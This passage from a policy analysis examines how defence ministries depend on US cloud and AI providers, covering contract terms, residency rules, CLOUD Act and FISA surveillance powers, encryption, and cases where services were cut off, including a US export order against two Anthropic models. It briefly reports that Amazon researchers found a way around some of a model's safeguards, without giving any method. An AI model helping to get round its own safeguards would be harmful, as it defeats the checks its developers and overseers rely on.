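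Even if the companies pay, Israel learns only which country has its data, and only after the transfer, when it is too late to challenge the order. JWCC has a more conventional rule that suppliers must report any unauthorised disclosure of non-public government information within 24 hours of learning about it. That is also too late to prevent the disclosure. JWCC protects stored data better by requiring suppliers to let the Pentagon alone control the encryption keys.

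### Why the contract does not override an order

A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so Nimbus could not release Google from US sanctions on an Israeli agency. If Google obeyed the sanctions, Israel could demand the contract's penalties and take the dispute to arbitration, which the contract provides for, according to The Jerusalem Post. The arbitrators could order Google to pay but could not lift the sanctions. Many contracts also excuse a party when a government order makes performance illegal. If Nimbus has such a clause, Google might not owe even the penalties.

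According to the leaked documents, Israeli officials noted that their demands about orders to hand over data "might collide" with US law, and that the companies would then have to choose between breaking the contract and breaking the law. When they drafted the terms, the officials thought foreign legal challenges were unlikely.

The clause is still useful against a voluntary withdrawal. A company under pressure from its staff must weigh their anger against large penalties, and can tell them it has no right to leave. The penalties might also give it a reason to contest a doubtful government order in court. Gupta wants smaller military powers' contracts to routinely forbid providers from withdrawing unilaterally during a conflict. Such a ban would also remove a check on how armed forces use the technology, because a supplier that found its cloud was supporting serious abuses would have to pay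 penalties to withdraw. Critics of the contract object mainly to this effect, which Israel intended.

### Who decides what counts as acceptable use

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements allow companies' AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". Google's agreement covers "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report carried by Hiru News. As in Israel's Nimbus contract, the customer's own law limits use in place of the supplier's policy. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers will usually decide what is lawful, since the supplier may not know what the Pentagon is doing on a classified network.

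An agreement could permit every lawful use and still limit how the Pentagon configures a model, or require the supplier to fix refusals. The full agreements are not public, so it is unclear whether they cover a model that refuses a lawful request.

Contracts also need to cover changes in the model itself. Gupta suggests that suppliers be required to disclose any material change in a model's capability or accuracy. JWCC requires suppliers to give 30 days' notice before making interface changes that would break the Pentagon's existing software. This would warn a unit that its tool was about to stop connecting, but not that a new version had become worse at finding vehicles. To guard against that, the ministry in the drone example would need a clause that fixes the model version and lets it test any replacement before adopting it.

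### How the customer leaves

JWCC requires each supplier to write a portability plan with instructions for extracting all of a user's data, including databases, files, system settings, activity logs and source code. The plan must also explain how the supplier will delete what the Pentagon leaves behind. To show what an exit would involve, suppliers describe and price hypothetical transfers of 100 gigabytes, 100 terabytes, 100 petabytes and 100 exabytes.

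The larger transfers would be slow. JWCC requires suppliers to have at least 40 gigabits per second of capacity on each continent for exchanging data with the Pentagon. At that speed, 100 terabytes would take less than six hours to copy, but 100 petabytes would take more than seven months. A supplier could use faster links or ship the disks, but either way the Pentagon would need the old service to keep running until the transfer finished.

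The instructions also cover only part of the work. JWCC excludes migration services, so the Pentagon must adapt its software to the new cloud or pay someone else to do it. Having four suppliers under one contract makes it easier to buy the replacement, but it does not make a program written for AWS run on Google's cloud. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also signed with several AI companies in May 2026, saying this would help it avoid lock-in.

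A portability plan is of little use to a customer that rents its AI model. The drone ministry could take the logs and prompts from its question-answering tool, but not the language model behind it. An exit clause would therefore have to guarantee continued access to the model while the ministry tests and installs a replacement, as the Pentagon had while it replaced Claude.

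## Residency law and foreign orders to hand over data

Many governments set rules on where a cloud provider may keep their data, so that individual buyers cannot concede the location in negotiations. These rules control which country the data is in, but have much less effect on which governments can demand it, because a government can serve an order on the provider's headquarters instead of the data centre.

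### The Pentagon's rule

DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 39*, a memo that contracting officers have had to follow since 1 February 2026, contains the current American rule. Cloud providers must keep all government data in the 50 states, the District of Columbia or outlying areas such as Puerto Rico and Guam. The only general exception is for data on DoD premises, which can be abroad, so a server on an American base in Germany would comply. The memo replaced older text but kept the substance of this rule, which is also in DFARS's *239.7602-2 Required storage of data within the United States or outlying areas*.

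The "authorizing official", who formally accepts the risk of running the system, must approve any other foreign location in writing, and the contracting officer must then notify the provider in writing. Providers must also include the standard cloud clause in every subcontract that may involve cloud services.

The clause distinguishes government data from "government-related data", which a contractor creates or obtains by storing, processing or transmitting government data. Many activity logs seem to fit that description. The location rule covers only government data, so this clause alone might not stop a provider from keeping such logs abroad, although other Pentagon security rules may be stricter. The provider may use the logs only to manage the system unless the Pentagon agrees to another use.

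The same clause requires a provider to promptly tell the contracting officer about any outside request for the data, including warrants and subpoenas from other American agencies. A European ministry could copy this requirement into its own contract, but it would help little if an American court ordered the provider to keep the request secret.

### Britain's guidance

Britain classifies government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. *Multi-region cloud and software-as-a-service* (2025), guidance that the Government Digital Service developed with the National Cyber Security Centre and others, allows public bodies to store and process OFFICIAL data abroad, including data marked SENSITIVE. They need satisfactory legal, data protection and security arrangements first. The guidance continues the "Cloud First" policy that Britain has had since 2013.

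The guidance recommends considering foreign regions partly for resilience, because a body that runs everything in one London region could lose it all in a single outage. It also notes that providers do not install the latest AI chips in every region. A strict residency rule could therefore force the drone ministry to train on older chips or wait for new ones.

Choosing a British region does not keep everything in Britain. Suppliers often have support staff around the world, and a software company may store its backups in another country. Public clouds also send data between regions to deliver a service, including metadata and billing data.

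The National Cyber Security Centre advises that public cloud is not designed to protect SECRET or TOP SECRET information, so systems that hold it need other hosting. This restricts the type of cloud more than the country where the data is kept, since Britain routinely keeps such information abroad, for example to support its troops.

The guidance is harder to follow on foreign law. It accepts as normal that some governments will be able to demand British data from a provider. But it also says it is "vital" for buyers to satisfy themselves that the supplier has no obligation to share government data in a way that conflicts with British law or policy. A buyer of American cloud services could hardly rule out such an obligation for every future order.

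Jarnecki thinks the guidance was needed because officials either hesitated to buy cloud or misunderstood the existing rules, which some assumed were stricter than they were. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government under fire over public sector guidance on using overseas clouds*, critics accused the government of sending mixed messages about its ambition to make Britain a technology superpower. That objection is about British industry at least as much as data security.

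### How far EU law reaches

The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not cover activities outside the scope of EU law or what member states do under the common foreign and security policy. A defence ministry's footage of enemy vehicles therefore falls mainly under national law, even when people are visible in it.

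The exclusion does not cover everything connected with defence. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law still applies when a state requires telecoms companies to hand over data for national security. A ministry's payroll is harder to describe as a national security activity than its targeting. The provider also has its own duties as a company, for instance to the officers whose names and login details it holds.

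The Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, requires cloud providers to take measures to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU where that access would break EU or national law. But it does not affect member states' powers over defence and national security, so a ministry would be unwise to treat it as its main protection.

National rules fill the gap, and they can conflict. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter aircraft through the Global Combat Air Programme. Jarnecki writes that at one stage they could not run a shared digital platform because their laws on classification and encryption did not match, or because they were unsure whether the laws matched. Data protection law can also restrict military training. Britain's version of the GDPR reportedly prevented soldiers from practising some electronic warfare techniques, including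 jamming drones.

### A criminal warrant for data in Europe

In 2013 American investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's e-mails, which Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, arguing that American warrants did not reach data stored abroad, and a federal appeals court sided with it in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, by passing the CLOUD Act. Under the Act, a provider must produce data within its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

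Suppose American prosecutors suspect a camera maker of bribing officials at the drone ministry, and they want the ministry's procurement files from its provider's local region. Federal, state and local authorities can make such demands, but only in criminal investigations. To get the contents of the files, they would normally have to show a judge probable cause and obtain a warrant for specific data. They would need only a subpoena, which usually doesn't require a judge's prior approval, to get the customer's name, payment details and session times.

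The provider then has to establish whether it controls the files. American courts generally ask whether a company has the legal right to obtain them, and some also ask whether it could obtain them in practice. An American company that runs the cloud region itself clearly has control, and so does one that can retrieve the data from its European subsidiary. If a local partner runs the cloud and the American company supplies only the software, the American company may have nothing to hand over, though this depends on what data its support staff can access.

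The test can also apply to European companies, because a provider that does enough business in the United States may come under American jurisdiction. Other countries make similar demands. In 2024 an Ontario court ordered the French provider OVHcloud to provide Canadian police with data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud challenged the order.

A provider can contest an American warrant as too broad or otherwise defective, or argue that complying would break another country's law. For example, the GDPR does not recognise a foreign court's order for personal data as valid in itself unless an international agreement supports it, and most countries protect military secrets through criminal law. The CLOUD Act created a procedure for such conflicts, which gives the provider 14 days to ask the court to cancel or change the demand if the customer is neither American nor resident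 in the United States.

But this procedure is available only for conflicts with the law of a country that has signed an executive agreement with the United States. Chavez lists two agreements in force, with Britain and Australia. A provider trying to protect a German ministry's files would have to rely on comity, an older doctrine under which judges weigh another country's interests against those of their own country, and the judge could still order it to produce the files.

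The ministry might not know about any of this, because a court can forbid the provider to tell its customer if there is reason to believe that notice would, for example, endanger someone, lead to the destruction of evidence or seriously jeopardise the investigation. Chavez reports that Google took one dispute over such orders to a federal appeals court, arguing that secrecy about its business customers' data violated its right to free speech. Since 2017, US Justice Department guidance has been that prosecutors should prefer to ask a business customer directly. In the bribery case, though, the ministry's own officials are under suspicion, so prosecutors would have good reason to go to the provider instead.

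The executive agreements were written mainly to speed up access to data. They let British police, for example, send an order for data about a serious crime straight to an American company instead of waiting for help from the US government. American investigators can use the agreements too, but they can still use their own warrants. One provision helps the customer's government by allowing the provider, even under a secrecy order, to tell a designated authority in the partner country that the United States has demanded the content of one of that country's nationals or residents. Britain, unlike Germany, therefore has a lawful way to learn some of what Israel reportedly tried to learn through coded payments.

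### Section 702 after its expiry

An intelligence agency can seek the ministry's plans without suspecting a crime. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) let agencies compel American providers to help them collect the communications of foreigners abroad. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence wrote the procedures, and a secret court reviewed them and could approve them for up to a year. The government could then send directives to providers without the court approving individual targets.

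*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives the intelligence director's estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The government says the programme contributes to more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing (Michigan Public, 2026).

Unlike the CLOUD Act, Section 702 has no express rule about data that a provider holds abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court usually issues its orders in secret, so a foreign ministry cannot easily find out how the US government applies the law to a data centre in Frankfurt. It would be risky to assume that the law doesn't apply to data there.

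Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection has continued because existing orders and directives remain valid until they run out. The secret court reportedly approved a new set of procedures in March, and *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service points out that the law still protects providers from lawsuits over these directives and that the court can still hold a provider in contempt, though some commentators suggested that providers might now refuse to cooperate. In 2008 the same court found that directives issued under an earlier surveillance law remained valid after that law expired.

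Supporters want Congress to restore the programme before its new members take office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, though its inclusion was still unsettled on 18 November. Sledge reports that Senator Ron Wyden and other opponents want major reforms first, in particular a warrant requirement for agencies searching the collected material for Americans' communications. That requirement would not protect a European officer whose messages were in the same database.

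If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after March. To get one, they will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that it uses the account or place they want to watch. This would protect many foreigners whom Section 702 exposed to surveillance, such as an engineer with no government ties. It would do little to protect a defence ministry, because FISA's definition of a foreign power includes foreign governments and their components.

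The president could also try to replace the lost intelligence. In June two senior Republican senators asked for plans to do so, including, if necessary, a draft executive order authorising surveillance.

### Collection that needs no provider

American agencies collect a great deal of data abroad under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981. They can tap foreign networks without sending any company an order. In 2013 the Washington Post reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American and British agencies had tapped the private links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres outside the United States. The data on those links was often unencrypted, and both companies then moved to encrypt it.

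Switching to a European provider does not remove this risk, because the agencies do not need the provider's cooperation. A small provider with weaker security could be an easier target than a hyperscaler. The ministry's defence against this kind of collection is good security.

Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022, puts some limits on US surveillance of foreigners. It requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and it created a body to review complaints. The order was designed to protect individuals' privacy, but it allows spying on a foreign defence ministry, because its list of legitimate purposes includes understanding the capabilities and intentions of foreign governments and militaries.

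| | CLOUD Act warrant | Section 702 directive | Executive Order 12333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Criminal investigation | Foreign intelligence | Foreign intelligence |
| Approval | A judge, for specific data | A secret court, for a year's procedures | The executive branch |
| Provider's help | Required | Required | Not needed |
| Notice to the customer | Possible, unless a court orders secrecy | None | None |
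| Present status | In force | Expired; existing directives continue until March 2027 | In force |

### What the providers have disclosed

In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that, without France's agreement, Microsoft would never give the US government the French citizens' data it held for public bodies. Carniaux said he could not, but added that no such transfer had ever happened. He said Microsoft resists requests it considers unfounded but has to comply with valid ones.

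The law he described binds every American provider, so his answer is no reason to prefer one of Microsoft's American competitors. It also shows that a provider can honestly promise only to contest an order and to hold as little readable data as possible.

The large providers publish regular counts of government requests for data. AWS said in 2025 that it had not given the US government any business or government customer's content from outside the United States since it began counting such disclosures in 2020. According to Chavez, Microsoft's report for the second half of 2025 discloses that the company produced a European business customer's content. The case shows that such disclosures now happen, but it does not contradict what Carniaux told the Senate about French public data, because Chavez does not identify the customer or say whether it was a public body.

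These reports are most useful for judging criminal demands. The companies count sealed orders but cannot describe them. American law lets them report national security demands only in broad ranges and after a delay, so a ministry could not tell from a report whether it was a target. Jarnecki cites the researcher Johan David Michels, who argues that this makes providers' promises of transparency less meaningful.

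### Whether Europeans exaggerate the risk

Jarnecki's judgement that Europeans exaggerate the risk from the CLOUD Act holds up fairly well for armed forces. The few published figures suggest that providers rarely hand over business customers' content stored abroad. The Act could expose a ministry's procurement files in a bribery case, but it is limited to criminal cases and so is poorly suited to gathering a foreign army's secrets.

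The assurance that providers can challenge warrants that conflict with foreign law is weaker. Jarnecki takes it from BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, and the CLOUD Act's special procedure for such challenges does not cover most European countries. Their governments depend on a judge's willingness to give weight to foreign law.

Section 702 was used against nearly 350,000 targets in a year without a court order for each one, which is hard to reconcile with Jarnecki's claim that intelligence surveillance has a high threshold. FISA's ordinary procedure has a higher threshold, but a foreign defence ministry meets its main condition by being part of a foreign government.

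European politicians may therefore be concentrating on the wrong law. When the European Commission presented its sovereignty plans in June 2026, its vice-president Henna Virkkunen singled out the CLOUD Act, Chavez reports. That focus may be reasonable for a hospital or a bank, but a defence ministry has more reason to worry about intelligence collection, which is secret and can properly target foreign militaries. The harm also depends on what the ministry already shares. It loses little if the United States reads drone detections that it sends to American commanders anyway, but it could lose a lot if its negotiating position or its plans for an operation that the United States opposes were read.

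### What customer-held keys protect

Encryption works against all three powers because it limits what anyone can read, even when the law lets them take the data. If the drone ministry encrypts its archive before uploading it and never gives the provider the key, the provider can hand over only encrypted files in response to a warrant. The CLOUD Act does not give investigators a new power to make a provider decrypt data.

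Many cloud services use a less strict arrangement. The provider encrypts each file with a data key, then locks that key with a master key on the ministry's own equipment. When a program needs the file, the provider's system sends a request to the ministry's equipment to unlock the data key. The ministry can log every request and refuse any of them. But each time it agrees, the data key and the file become readable on the provider's machines for as long as the program runs.

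If a ministry uses this arrangement, the provider can't meet an agency's demand by copying a readable file from its disks. It would have to capture the data while the program was running, which is more difficult and resembles a wiretap more than a search of stored files. American criminal law sets stricter conditions for this kind of capture, but intelligence law can require a provider's active assistance, so the arrangement protects data better from prosecutors than from intelligence agencies.

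Keys also do little to protect metadata, which includes account details, connection times and the amount of computing a customer uses. In October 2026 the messaging service Signal, which cannot read its users' messages, gave an American grand jury only an account's creation time and last connection date, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. A cloud provider holds far more because it needs records for billing. Those records could show that the drone ministry had suddenly rented twice as many accelerators, or that analysts in one brigade were working through the night. That could reveal preparations for an operation even if nobody saw the video.

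Holding the keys also carries a risk, because the provider cannot restore the data if the ministry loses the keys. In a war, the ministry would need to keep copies of its keys as far from the fighting as the copies of its data.

### Confidential computing for inference and training

With confidential computing, the processor keeps the program's memory encrypted and decrypts data only inside a protected area, which the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Before sending its keys, the ministry requests an attestation from the hardware, which is a signed statement identifying the hardware and the software it is running. If the statement is correct, the ministry's equipment releases the keys only to the protected area.

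AI needs this protection on the accelerators as well as the main processor, and Nvidia has offered it since the H100. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested that chip in 2024 and found that the protected mode slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the processor and the accelerator. With a slowdown that small, the ministry could reasonably run its vehicle detector this way in an ordinary cloud region.

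The question-answering tool is harder to protect, because the AI company supplies the software that runs inside the protected area. If that software keeps a copy of each question or sends it elsewhere, the chip will not stop it. The ministry, or someone it trusts, would need to inspect the software, and the ministry would then need to check that the attestation matches the inspected version.

Training is even harder to protect. Even the ministry's modest job uses a few dozen accelerators in several machines, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The protection has to cover every accelerator and every link between them, and encrypting that traffic takes time. Chavez concludes that confidential computing is getting closer to solving the problem for inference but does not yet solve it completely, especially for large-scale training.

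The hardware is also known to be vulnerable to someone with physical access. In October 2025, a team including researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They could then forge attestations, including for Nvidia's protected mode. Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against such physical attacks.

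That exclusion matters because the provider owns the building. Confidential computing makes it much harder for an administrator to read the ministry's data remotely, and it would probably protect the data from an ordinary warrant. But an intelligence agency with the provider's help could have hours of physical access to the machine. The ministry would do better to use its own small cluster to train on footage it could not risk the United States seeing, and use the cloud to store the encrypted archive.

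## How cloud and AI services have been cut off

Encryption keys do not stop a provider from closing a ministry's account. Since 2022, American companies have withdrawn or restricted services to several governments and an international court, sometimes on the US government's orders and sometimes by their own choice. No foreign army lost its whole cloud in any of the public cases, but the cases show how much warning customers got and which protections helped them.

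### How Washington can stop a service

Sanctions are the most direct legal way to cut off service. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad, and then block transactions connected with it. Chavez explains that, in practice, the Treasury Department lists a person or organisation, and American companies may no longer do business with them. If the Treasury listed a defence ministry, its hyperscaler would have to close the account.

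Rudolph (2025), in *A ‘Kill Switch’ Could Shutter Europe’s Access to US Tech*, writes that using IEEPA against cloud providers' European customers would be unprecedented but that courts have usually deferred to presidents who invoke the law. Rudolph is a former head of the White House budget office's cyber and national security unit. A US trade court rejected President Trump's use of IEEPA for tariffs in May 2025. But presidents normally use the law to block business with a named customer, which is a different power from taxing imports.

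The Commerce Department can also use export controls. It can put a customer on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to send that customer American technology. It can also restrict exports by country, by use or by the user's nationality. Some of its rules cover products made abroad with American technology, so a listed ministry could struggle to get new chips even for a European-owned cloud.

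It is less clear that the Entity List would stop a rented service. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. On that reading, a listed ministry might lose software downloads but could still log in to a provider's machines. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department explicit power over remote access, but in June 2026 the department acted as if it already had that power.

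Commerce can send a company a private "is-informed" letter telling it that it now needs a licence for a particular activity, without first publishing a rule. Because the letter is private, a foreign customer may learn of the restriction only when the service stops. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China.

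The US government can also put pressure on a provider through the provider's federal contracts. Trump threatened Elon Musk's contracts during a public quarrel in 2025, and Rudolph suggests that a president could do the same to providers that keep serving a disfavoured European customer. The companies would probably sue. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon showed that it was willing to use its buying power against a supplier, although that dispute was about the Pentagon's own use of AI.

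A government can sometimes restrict access to an AI service just by asking the provider. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models at first to a "small group of trusted partners", reportedly because the US government asked it to, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Nobody lost a service they already had, but foreign customers could do little to challenge the delay because the government had issued no order.

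### The International Criminal Court prosecutor's e-mail

In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had blocked Khan's e-mail account and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. heise online's *Criminal Court* cites the agency's report that other suppliers had also restricted their work for the court for fear of the US authorities.

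Microsoft denied the report. Its president, Brad Smith, said that the company's measures had "in no way included the termination of services to the ICC", according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. His statement refers to the court as a whole, so it could be true even if Microsoft had closed one person's account. The British government accepted the denial at the time. When a member of Parliament asked what the case meant for Britain's own use of Microsoft products, a minister replied that the company had strongly denied the report and that further comment would be inappropriate, according to Parallel Parliament's *Microsoft* (2025).

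In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that it was "the ICC's decision to terminate" Khan's service, not Microsoft's (*UK trade deal with the US, India and EU*, 2026). He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital service decides which members can use their e-mail. Chavez reports that Microsoft later corrected this testimony as inaccurate, after press reports indicated that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose all service.

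If those reports are right, it matters little who disabled the account, because the court was choosing under a threat to all its e-mail that followed from a sanction on one man. If Washington sanctioned one of a defence ministry's generals, the ministry could face the same choice between removing the general from its systems and risking the loss of a service that thousands of other people used.

The case of the Swiss bank MBaer shows that a proposed measure can be enough to bring down a company. In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer. The next day the bank, which was already fighting a Swiss order to revoke its licence, dropped its appeal and went into liquidation. Chavez writes that the measure never became final. A ministry would not collapse like a bank, but its suppliers might well start to withdraw before an order took effect.

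### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to selected organisations, for finding and fixing software weaknesses. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. On the evening of 11 June Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models, reported the finding to the government, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

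The shutdown took less than a day. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. An official said the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Anthropic did not comply until it received a formal letter from the Commerce Department, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

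The letter required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. This included citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it blocked everyone from both models, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic and the government disagreed about the danger. The company said other public models could find the same software flaws. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access itself. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers saw the order as further punishment for the company's dispute with the Pentagon, while others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how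 dangerous Mythos was.

The legal basis was also disputed. According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using those grounds to demand a licence for every foreigner. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. The government later withdrew the order, but that did not settle whether it has this power.

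### What happened on clouds outside the United States

AWS had launched Fable 5 in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to AWS News (2026). The order was addressed to Anthropic, not AWS, but the Swedish region lost the model too. AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to a notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

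EU hosting and a contract with AWS did not protect a customer in Stockholm from losing access to Fable. AWS removed the model because the model's owner had to obey an American order. A European-owned cloud that offered Fable under the same kind of arrangement would presumably have lost it too.

Customers of other services also lost the model. GitHub (2026), Microsoft's software development platform, suspended Fable across all versions of its Copilot assistant on 12 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), dated 30 June, says the company still had to restore access on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so the withdrawal reached all three hyperscalers.

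The damage was limited because Fable had been on sale for only three days and older Claude models kept working. If the drone ministry's question-answering tool had used Fable, the ministry's engineers could have switched it to an older model that evening and accepted weaker answers. The vehicle detector would have kept working, since the ministry holds its weights. Losing a model would have been much more disruptive if the ministry had spent a year building it into its systems and had no older version to return to.

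### Which allied institutions lost access

After weeks of negotiation over Mythos, Anthropic offered the European Union access in early June, but the EU lost it days later because of the US order, Chatham House reports. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had an invitation but could not get access after the order, according to Outlook Business. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reports that some of the roughly 200 organisations that already had an older version, Mythos Preview, kept it.

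The order also cut off parts of the US National Security Agency from Mythos 5, and an official said the teams who test the agency's networks by attacking them could no longer use Mythos, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency may still have had access to earlier versions. No public account identifies a foreign armed force that lost a working system.

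American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain "trusted partners", all of them American, from the controls on Mythos 5, and their foreign employees could use it too. On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. Fable was publicly available again the next day. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirms that it was working on AWS that day.

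Allies did not automatically get access to later versions. By September ENISA still could not use the newer Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had reportedly not given it to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. An institution that keeps its current model but is denied the next one can fall behind without anyone cutting it off, because the old model gradually becomes less useful.

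### Microsoft and Unit 8200

The best-documented case of a provider acting on its own involves Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) describes how the unit reportedly began storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud in 2022. Intelligence sources said the unit's own infrastructure could not hold the calls of a whole population. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands reportedly held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

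Journalists found the problem that led Microsoft to cut off some services to the Israeli defence ministry. In May 2025, Microsoft said that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. After the Guardian and its partners published their investigation on 6 August, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September, it announced that it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including certain storage and AI services.

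The company relied on its standard terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and no American or Dutch official ordered it to act. It kept working for Israel in other areas. The Project Nimbus contract reportedly bars Google and Amazon from withdrawing services in this way.

Microsoft said it based its decision only on its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages, and did not open the unit's files. Encryption keys held by the customer would therefore not have protected the unit. Microsoft also said it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers. An army that runs the software itself is less exposed to this kind of decision, but it has to supply the machines.

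Israeli military officials told the local press that the unit had expected the decision and backed up its data before losing access, and that the army's operations had suffered no damage. They had an obvious reason to say so, but the backup is plausible because the unit had 50 days between the newspaper report and Microsoft's announcement. At the 40 gigabits per second that the Pentagon requires of its suppliers, copying 11,500 terabytes would take about 27 days. In the four and a half hours between the Commerce Department's letter and the loss of Fable, the same connection could have copied less than 1% of that amount.

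Even with a copy of the data, the unit would still have needed somewhere to store the calls and software to search them. Amazon was reportedly going to take the data, but a customer that no other provider would accept would find the service much harder to replace.

Berger sees some value in the company's power, because courts and governments tend to approve intrusive surveillance during a war and an outside company can refuse to take part. But a company can also misjudge a lawful programme, and the customer has little chance to appeal. Berger suggests that American lawmakers could consider giving the federal government a say in such decisions. That might reassure the closest partners of the United States, but it would also give the US government more influence over whether a foreign army keeps its cloud services.

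### Starlink and Maxar in Ukraine

Suppliers can also restrict services that armed forces use alongside the cloud, such as SpaceX's Starlink, on which users of Delta in Ukraine rely. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX, has said that in 2022 he refused a request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, because it was for an attack on the Russian fleet. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of the network to control drones.

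Chavez points out that SpaceX did not need a government order to impose these limits, because it controlled the service and set the terms. Unlike an account closure, the limits let Ukraine keep using the network for most purposes, though not everywhere or for every kind of attack. A unit in an uncovered area could not have reached Delta through Starlink even if every data centre had been working.

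Maxar, an American satellite company, cut off some Ukrainian users for a different reason. In March 2025 the Trump administration paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine. Maxar suspended Ukrainian accounts on a platform the US government uses to share commercial satellite images it has paid for, and said the government had made the decision. The administration resumed intelligence sharing about a week later.

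The US government didn't need sanctions or export controls to cut off Ukraine's access, because it was the paying customer and Ukraine had access with its permission. An ally that receives cloud or AI services under an American programme could lose them just as easily. If the ally held the contract itself, Washington would at least have to use one of its legal powers to cut off the service.

### How the cases compare

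| Case | Who decided | Authority | Notice | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICC prosecutor, 2025 | US government; Microsoft and the court disputed who acted | Sanctions | Not public | One e-mail account | No restoration announced |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Export controls | Hours | Two AI models, for nearly all users | Controls lasted 18 days |
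| Unit 8200, September 2025 | Microsoft | Its terms of service | No formal period known; press reports 50 days earlier | Some storage and AI services | No restoration announced |
| Starlink in Ukraine, from 2022 | SpaceX | Its control of the service | Not public | Some areas and uses | Varied |
| Maxar images, March 2025 | US government | Its own contract with Maxar | Little or none | Ukrainian accounts on a US government platform | About a week |

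The two longest-lasting cut-offs were also the narrowest. Microsoft's action affected one intelligence programme and the ICC case affected one man, so few other customers had a reason to complain. The June order cut off American businesses from Fable and part of an American intelligence agency from Mythos, and the government reversed it in less than three weeks. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a ministry that is the only customer cut off should probably not expect such a quick reversal.

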